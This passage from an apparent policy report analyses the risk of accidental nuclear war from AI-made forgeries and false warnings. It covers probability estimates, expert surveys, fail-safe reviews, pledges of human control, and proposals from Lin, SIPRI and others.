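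Each number in the chain has to be the probability of a failure given that the earlier ones have already happened. A hotline might fail in 20% of ordinary tests but more often when a forgery has just deceived the warning staff, because the forger may have cut the line too. Delegated authority creates a similar link, because when a connection breaks, a correction can't get through and a commander may also gain permission to fire.

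Averages hide this. Suppose an attack happens in one year out of ten. The true average risk is:

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.00135

An analyst who averages each term over the ten years and then multiplies gets:

0.55 × 0.12 × 0.24 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0008

The second answer is about 40% too low because it treats the bad values as if they fell in different years. They all fall in the year of the attack, which accounts for two-thirds of the total risk.

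Barrett and colleagues treat nearly all their inputs as uncorrelated. For instance, they assume that terrorists would not time a nuclear attack to coincide with a US–Russia crisis, though they acknowledge that this may be wrong. A forger very probably would choose a crisis, because a forgery would be most believable then.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) break the risk that smaller wars draw in great powers into a product of similar terms. They find that shorter decision times and a degraded information environment recur across several pathways. Adding the separate estimates understates the total risk when pathways reinforce each other, but it may also count a shared cause more than once. They do not try to work out which error is larger.

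### Ranking the factors

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time and measuring how much the result changes. When the risk is a simple product of terms, this cannot rank the terms by importance, because cutting any of them by 1% cuts the risk by 1%. The analyst can rank them only by considering how far each could realistically change, or when the model includes more than one route to war.

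In the worked example, doubling the false signals alone adds 0.0005 to the yearly risk, and tripling either of the next two terms alone adds 0.001. Adding these three increases to the original risk gives 0.003, a third of the 0.009 that results when all three changes happen together. Testing factors one at a time therefore understates the risk from an attack that affects several at once.

The ranking of safeguards also depends on the starting point. An example is the choice between a hardened hotline, which fails 20% of the time even under attack, and extra sensors, which halve the chance that a false signal survives.

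| Safeguard | Risk in a year without an attack | Risk in a year with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| Hardened hotline | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Extra sensors | 0.00025 | 0.0045 |

The hotline is a better purchase than the sensors if an attack occurs, but it appears worthless in a quiet year because the existing line performs just as well. A government that ranked its options on peacetime data would therefore choose the sensors.

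Barrett and colleagues rank their inputs by how closely the uncertainty in each one tracks the uncertainty in the result. Decision time, the yearly number of serious alarms, the likelihood that an apparent attack comes from land or from a submarine, and leaders' willingness to fire ranked highest. Their order depends on whether leaders might fire in calm periods. This method identifies what researchers most need to find out, which may differ from what is most dangerous, because a dangerous factor would rank low if its value were fairly certain.

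Lowering the false-alarm rate in the model reduced the estimated risk by a smaller proportion, which is partly a product of the method. Fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers usually reject them, so the model assigns a higher chance that the next one goes to the president.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Where records are missing, researchers ask people to estimate the risk. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters considered fictional crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of it escalating to 100 more deaths, an enemy nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use and finally a nuclear strike on a US state.

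Participants' estimates of the probability that one China scenario would lead to all-out nuclear war spanned twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis began afresh every second, one participant's figures implied such a war after 11 seconds on average, while another's implied one after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Multiplying very small probabilities together exaggerates such gaps, but the participants also disagreed about which route escalation would take.

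Participants agreed more on where a 1% improvement would help most, which was in the last steps, after nuclear weapons were already in use or on alert. But they struggled to suggest practical ways to make such improvements. The organisers thought early nuclear alerts were a more promising target. On average, participants' figures implied a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary's alert would come before the 100 extra deaths, and governments have real alerts to study.

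*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

They also asked about the probability of an inadvertent nuclear detonation before 2030, using Barrett and colleagues' definition. The experts' median was 1.3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.1%. Over the same period of nearly six years, the 2013 model's median would give about 5% for the United States and Russia alone, which is roughly four times the experts' median and fifty times the superforecasters'. The experts disagreed widely, though, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.1% to 10%.

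The survey then asked how much six policies would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

| Policy | Experts' median reduction | Superforecasters' median reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Fail-safe reviews in all nuclear-armed states | 20% | 10% |
| Shared risk assessment of AI in nuclear command, with a pause on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
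| End of the US president's sole launch authority | 10% | 3% |
| All six policies, including two treaties | 50% | 42% |

If the six effects were independent, the experts' separate estimates would combine to a reduction of about 65%. The experts instead estimated 50%, which suggests that they expect the policies to overlap. The superforecasters' figures don't show this pattern. About one respondent in eleven thought ending sole authority would increase the risk, often because it might slow a response. All these figures cover catastrophes of every origin, so they may understate how much a hotline would reduce the risk from false warnings.

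The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a more recent survey released in September 2026, drew on 111 American national security professionals and other specialists. Among the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, 62% picked mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings and 62% picked excessive trust in AI under time pressure. These opinions support including both risks in a model but don't provide probabilities for them.

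### What outsiders can observe

Anyone can look up most of the contextual factors on SIPRI's list, such as doctrine and geography, but the quantities in the chain are harder to obtain.

| Term | Indicators outsiders can observe | Indicators only governments hold |
|---|---|---|
| False signals per year | Missile tests, space launches and forgeries that fact-checkers record | Alarms at each level of seriousness, and false reports that reached analysts |
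| Chance that staff do not dismiss one in time | Missile speeds and, roughly, submarine patrol areas | Minutes taken to resolve each alarm, and error rates of warning software |
| Chance that communication fails | Published agreements and publicly refused calls | Results of hotline tests, and outages in links to the forces |
| Chance that someone fires | Published laws, doctrine and usual alert status | Instructions to commanders, and decisions in exercises |

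The public indicators mostly describe the conditions for an error, and the indicators that would show how often errors occur are secret. NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, which is why a model from 2013 used data from 1983. Some failures do become public. In October 2010, for example, launch controllers lost contact with 50 American nuclear missiles for 45 minutes. But outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from these incidents, because they do not know how many others there were.

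Forecasters can follow public indicators during a crisis. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, one group produced forecasts on tensions between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran, within 12 hours. That is fast enough for a dispute that lasts days, but too slow to help after an early-warning alert.

### No accident to check against

No nuclear war has ever begun by accident, so nobody can check a model's estimate against an observed frequency. The US Congress ordered a study of the methods, and the first report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), found "a fundamental lack of direct evidence". It concluded that analysts often have only expert judgement to rely on, and that many of the factors depend on one another. The second report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and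 Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), added that a reliable analysis must in principle include every route to the outcome. The 2013 fault tree does not include AI-made deception, which is one such route.

Modellers reply that they can measure the parts of a disaster that has never happened. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that analysts can study the sequence of events that would lead to it, as engineers do for reactors and spacecraft. This method works well for the early steps. For example, American warning staff dealt with hundreds of false alarms in the years for which records exist, so analysts can count how often they occur. The method fails at the last step, because nobody can test thousands of times, as engineers would with a valve, how a president acts when he or she believes that missiles are coming.

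The absence of accidental nuclear war so far is some evidence that the risk is low, though less than it might seem. If an event has not occurred in n years, its annual probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues applied this formula to the 37 years from 1975 and got a ceiling of 8% a year, well above their own estimates. Adding the 14 years since then lowers the ceiling only to about 6%. With a risk of 2% a year, there would still be a 36% chance of 51 years without such a war, and with a risk of 0.05% it would be almost certain, so the record favours the lower figure by less than three to one.

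The National Academies suggest that comparing risks may be more useful to decision-makers than estimating them outright, and the worked example supports this. If the chance that someone fires is 0.001 instead of 0.05, the yearly risk falls fiftyfold, but the attack still multiplies it by 18. This is because the chance of firing, the unknown last term, cancels out of the comparison as long as the attack doesn't change it. A forgery that frightens a leader into firing would change it.

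## Fail-safe reviews and pledges of human control

A government can look for weak points in its own nuclear system without a reliable estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war. In a nuclear fail-safe review, independent experts with access to secret information examine a country's weapons, warning sensors and command links for ways that an accident, an unauthorised act or a mistake could lead to nuclear use. Only the United States has publicly acknowledged full reviews of this kind. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions are more common, but a leader deceived by a forgery can keep such a pledge and still start a war.

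### What a fail-safe review examines

The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering, where it describes a system that causes no catastrophe when part of it breaks. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces its nuclear use to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so a communications failure stopped an attack. By contrast, such a failure can help permit an attack when launch authority has been pre-delegated.

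The first American review ran from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, writes that the review authorised more than 50 steps. One of them probably led the US Navy to add coded control devices to its submarine-launched Trident missiles in the late 1990s.

Congress ordered a second review in its defence law for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The review covered the weapons, the command system, and the systems that detect and assess attacks. It was meant to reduce dangers including mistaken use "through false warning of an attack", according to *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that campaigns for these reviews.

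The review's findings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers tested the system against AI-made deception. Accounts also differ on whether Congress has been briefed. According to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, but Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that no briefing had yet taken place. NTI is probably better informed, because it worked with Congress to bring the review about.

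France and Britain have related arrangements under other names. French law separates the people who would carry out a nuclear order from those responsible for security, and the government reports to parliament on how this works. Britain has a secretive group that audits its nuclear forces for weaknesses.

In September 2026 NTI called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct new fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that earlier reviews may have relied on three assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before use. NTI also wants governments to find out where they already use AI, including in intelligence analysis and decision support outside the command system, where the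 false report about a Chinese ship began in 2026.

### Following a forged warning to a launch order

A review could trace one forged warning from its arrival to an order. The reviewers would use a separate copy of the system, because exercise data on live screens caused the false alarm of November 1979. They might prepare a mock intelligence report that a rival is about to fire, and pair it with an ambiguous radar reading. Staff would know that they were in an exercise, but not which items were false.

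| Stage | What the reviewers record | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The report arrives | Which offices and software receive it | A summary moves on without its source |
| Analysts assess it | Minutes taken and evidence sought | They examine only the report itself |
| Warning staff combine it with the radar reading | Whether they treat the two as independent | The forgery counts as confirmation |
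| Advisers brief the leader | Which doubts and options they mention | Every option is a strike |
| The leader gives an order | Who can question it, and for how long | Crews can check only that it is authentic |

After each stage, the reviewers should continue as if the forgery had succeeded, even if the staff caught it. If the test stopped when the staff caught a forgery, the reviewers would learn how well analysts detect fakes but not what would happen if they missed one.

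Even if locks and two-person rules worked perfectly, they would let a deceived leader's launch order through, because the leader really gave it. Most safeguards against deception therefore have to act before the leader gives the order. Andreasen's list of possible measures includes an exception, a device for destroying a missile in flight after a mistaken launch, but it would give an enemy a powerful reason to steal its codes.

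Even if none of 40 mock forgeries reached the leader in an exercise, the true share that would get through could still be as high as 7% with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/40)). The share may be higher in a real crisis, because people in an exercise expect tricks.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their political statement did not define control or provide a way to check compliance. The United States, Britain and France had already made broader commitments in 2022.

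The table compares these positions with votes on a UN resolution, proposed by Mexico in 2025, about AI in nuclear command systems. The positions come from Lin and from *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* lists the states that voted against the resolution in committee.

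| State | Position on human control | Voted against the resolution in committee? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Yes |
| Britain | Human political control at all times, however it uses AI | Yes |
| France | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
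| Russia | No clear official position, though its missile commander called replacing a human "currently impractical" | Yes |
| Pakistan | Signed a summit document on responsible military AI | No |
| India | No clear official position | No |
| Israel, North Korea | No clear official position | Yes |

The committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, which is probably the full Assembly's. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate all nuclear weapons, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

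Three governments that had promised human control thus voted against a demand for it. They may have objected to its link to disarmament or its coverage of whole command systems. Officials from states without nuclear weapons also had concerns when the United States sought support for a 2023 declaration on military AI. They worried that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The final version left the promise out.

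A wider resolution on military AI, which arranged informal talks in Geneva, passed by 167 votes to 5. Russia and the United States were among the five opponents, according to the United Nations record. In December 2026, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

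### How a deceived leader can keep the pledge

Lin describes a command chain in which software processes the satellite and radar data and sends the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader makes the final decision, which satisfies the pledge of human control, but has only the information the software supplies. Lin adds that nobody has settled whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or only deciding whether to launch.

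Requiring human control over more steps would help, but deception can work without any automation. People made every decision in the 2026 ship incident, and they still nearly sent troops aboard because of a false report. If a dozen officers read a forged report and pass it up to the president, humans have handled every step and the president is still misinformed.

Diplomats have gone further in talks about conventional autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report on states' views, which Su and colleagues summarise, found that people need enough information about a weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to exercise judgement and interrupt the system. In a similar nuclear pledge, states might promise that no leader will order a launch without evidence independent of both the AI system and any material an outsider could have planted. Rivals could not verify such a promise, but a fail-safe review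 could test whether a government's procedures comply with it.

Daryl Kimball's editorial for the Arms Control Association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. These would restrain software that acts wrongly, but would do little about a president misled by a convincing forgery.

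### Four ways to gain time or a second opinion

A government that gives up launch on warning waits for a nuclear explosion before it retaliates. Waiting removes the most urgent deadline, and an explosion is evidence that no forger could produce. If the attack is real, the government loses its missiles in silos. Defenders of launch on warning object that a rival sure of destroying those missiles would have more reason to strike. The reply is that the rival would still face the government's submarines, which is a strong argument for the United States but a weak one for a state with few submarines. A government can also make this change in private, because it protects against the government's own mistakes whether or not its rival believes the change was made.

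Lowering alert levels by storing warheads away from missiles puts hours or days of work between a decision and a launch, so a forgery would have to go undetected for much longer. It also limits what a misled commander with advance authority could do at once. However, it slows the state's response and makes its storage sites valuable targets. Critics fear a race to reassemble weapons in a crisis, in which the side that finished first might strike. A forged report that the other side had started could set off that race. Keeping a submarine force at sea would reduce the advantage of finishing first. China and India usually keep warheads and launchers apart, so the arrangement is workable, although neither has faced a crisis on the scale of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis while using it. In the 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues, the risk was also lower when American and Russian forces spent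 half their time off alert.

Requiring a second official's consent reduces the danger of one person deciding alone, but how much depends on whether the second person has separate information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two officials would approve a launch on a particular false warning 30% of the time. If they judge independently, both approve 9% of the time. If they hear the same forged briefing and the second approves in 80% of the cases where the first does, both approve 24% of the time.

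Requiring a second official's consent takes time that leaders may not have, and it can block a justified response. If each official would independently approve retaliation for a real attack 90% of the time, both would approve it only 81% of the time. An enemy might also hope to prevent retaliation by killing either one, though named deputies would reduce that danger. A better answer is to require the second consent only until a nuclear weapon has exploded, then let the leader act alone. This would keep the check on launches prompted by false warnings without hindering retaliation for a confirmed attack.

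Building more survivable forces would address the fear of losing the arsenal, which underlies both launch on warning and pre-delegated authority. If enough weapons can survive a first strike, a leader loses little by waiting. But new submarines or mobile launchers are expensive, and a rival may see them as a build-up. Replacing vulnerable weapons would look less threatening than adding to them. Lin notes that a country could also scrap its silo missiles, though he does not take a position on whether it should. Opponents of scrapping them can reply that the remaining forces would be easier to target, especially if AI and better sensors help an enemy find submarines. That danger is still largely hypothetical, while false alarms have already occurred, but it is a good reason not to rely permanently on one type of weapon.

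### Using AI to check warnings

AI could also lengthen decision time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that it can recognise patterns in warning data faster than people, giving leaders more time to calm a crisis. The extra time helps only if people don't have to spend it working out why an opaque system raised the alarm. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a system trained on other events may misread the signals that matter most.

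Lin thinks an AI that combined all early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the November 1979 alarm as real, but that depends on which data it received. It could have flagged the contradiction between NORAD's contaminated feed and the direct satellite and radar reports if it had received both. With only NORAD's feed, it would have missed the contradiction and might have discouraged staff from checking further. The sensor-combining technology that Agahi describes should therefore also show staff the original readings.

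Detecting forged media is harder, because a forger can adapt. Suppose that one incoming item in 20 is forged, and that a detector catches 95% of forgeries but also flags 5% of genuine items. Half of the flagged items would be genuine, and one of those might be a rival leader's real denial. An item that passes has only a 0.3% chance of being forged. If forgers learn to fool the detector half the time, that chance rises to 2.7%, but staff may still trust a pass as much as before. A pass should therefore never count as evidence that an attack is under way.

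### Lin's principles for AI in nuclear forces

Lin published five principles on AI and nuclear weapons in 2025. Humans should remain the most important element in nuclear command. Governments should judge AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture, since a warning error is more dangerous when a state may launch on warning. Governments should not expect agreements to limit AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that runs on it. Governments can still reduce the risks of their own AI. Finally, AI can strengthen human control, for example by helping to decide who should have access to weapons.

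In the fourth and most practical principle, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. He suggests that policymakers consider how many a given use meets, without reducing them to one score. The table applies his conditions to four uses. The entries for maintenance largely follow his examples, and the others are rough judgements.

| Condition | Predicting maintenance | Cross-checking sensors | Detecting forgeries | Forecasting a rival's intentions |
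|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Civilian firms do something similar | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Sometimes | In a slow crisis | In a slow crisis |
| Testers can compare it with known facts | Yes | Yes, for past launches | Partly, as forgers adapt | Rarely |
| The system works without it | Yes | If staff keep the raw readings | Yes | Yes |
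| Something limits the damage of a failure | Yes | If other evidence is required | If other evidence is required | Only if leaders distrust it |

Using AI to cross-check sensors is risky under Lin's first condition but does fairly well on the others, provided that staff can work without the software. Using it to forecast intentions does worst, and Lin singles out judgements about intent as poorly suited to AI. None of his six conditions covers hostile manipulation. A tool could meet them all in peacetime and still fail against an adversary who had studied it, so a government worried about deception should also require that independent testers have tried to fool the tool.

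### SIPRI's proposals, from easy to hard

Su and colleagues propose a range of measures on AI and nuclear weapons. The easiest are those a government can adopt alone, since the rest depend on rivals who distrust one another. The table lists the main measures in rough order of feasibility.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Likely effect on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Cover AI failures and threats to information in fail-safe reviews | One government | Could expose weak checks |
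| Set stricter national standards for AI in nuclear systems | One government and its contractors | Better-tested software |
| Publish national policies on AI in nuclear forces | One government | Small |
| Collect states' views on the risks in a UN study | Enough UN members | Small |
| Create hotlines for AI-related incidents | Two rivals | Could correct a falsehood, if someone answers |
| Agree rules of conduct for AI-enabled forces | Rival armed forces | Fewer real incidents for a forger to exploit |
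| Ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems | All nuclear-armed states | Almost none |

Su and colleagues are more hopeful about the last item, the ban, which they offer as an example of an easily achievable near-term goal because no such weapon is thought to be in operation. But they say it might have to cover every platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, and Russia is reportedly developing a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo. Lin's objection about verification also applies to the ban. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons in general produced only a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, after Russian opposition weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

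Rules of conduct have better precedents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, and in 1989 they signed a similar agreement on dangerous military activities. Both agreements governed behaviour that the other side could see. A comparable rule for AI might limit how close an uncrewed submarine may come to a missile submarine, since that distance is easier to observe than the uncrewed submarine's code.

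Diplomatic conditions are poor. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless argues that there is more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear questions. The Biden–Xi statement supports that view, though neither leader had to change any weapons or procedures to make it. Su and colleagues think a new forum on the subject is unrealistic for now and recommend using existing summits and working groups.

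### What is in force

| Status in December 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| In use | American coded locks and two-person rules; France's separate security chain; Chinese and Indian separation of most warheads from launchers |
| Done once or twice, with no standing programme known | American fail-safe reviews |
| Announced, with no outside check | American, British and French commitments to human control; the Biden–Xi statement |
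| Adopted but not binding | UN resolution 80/23 |
| In development | American software for combining and checking sensor data |
| Only proposed | Fail-safe reviews covering AI in every nuclear-armed state; automated firebreaks; a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons; an end to American and Russian launch on warning; a second official's consent to an American launch |
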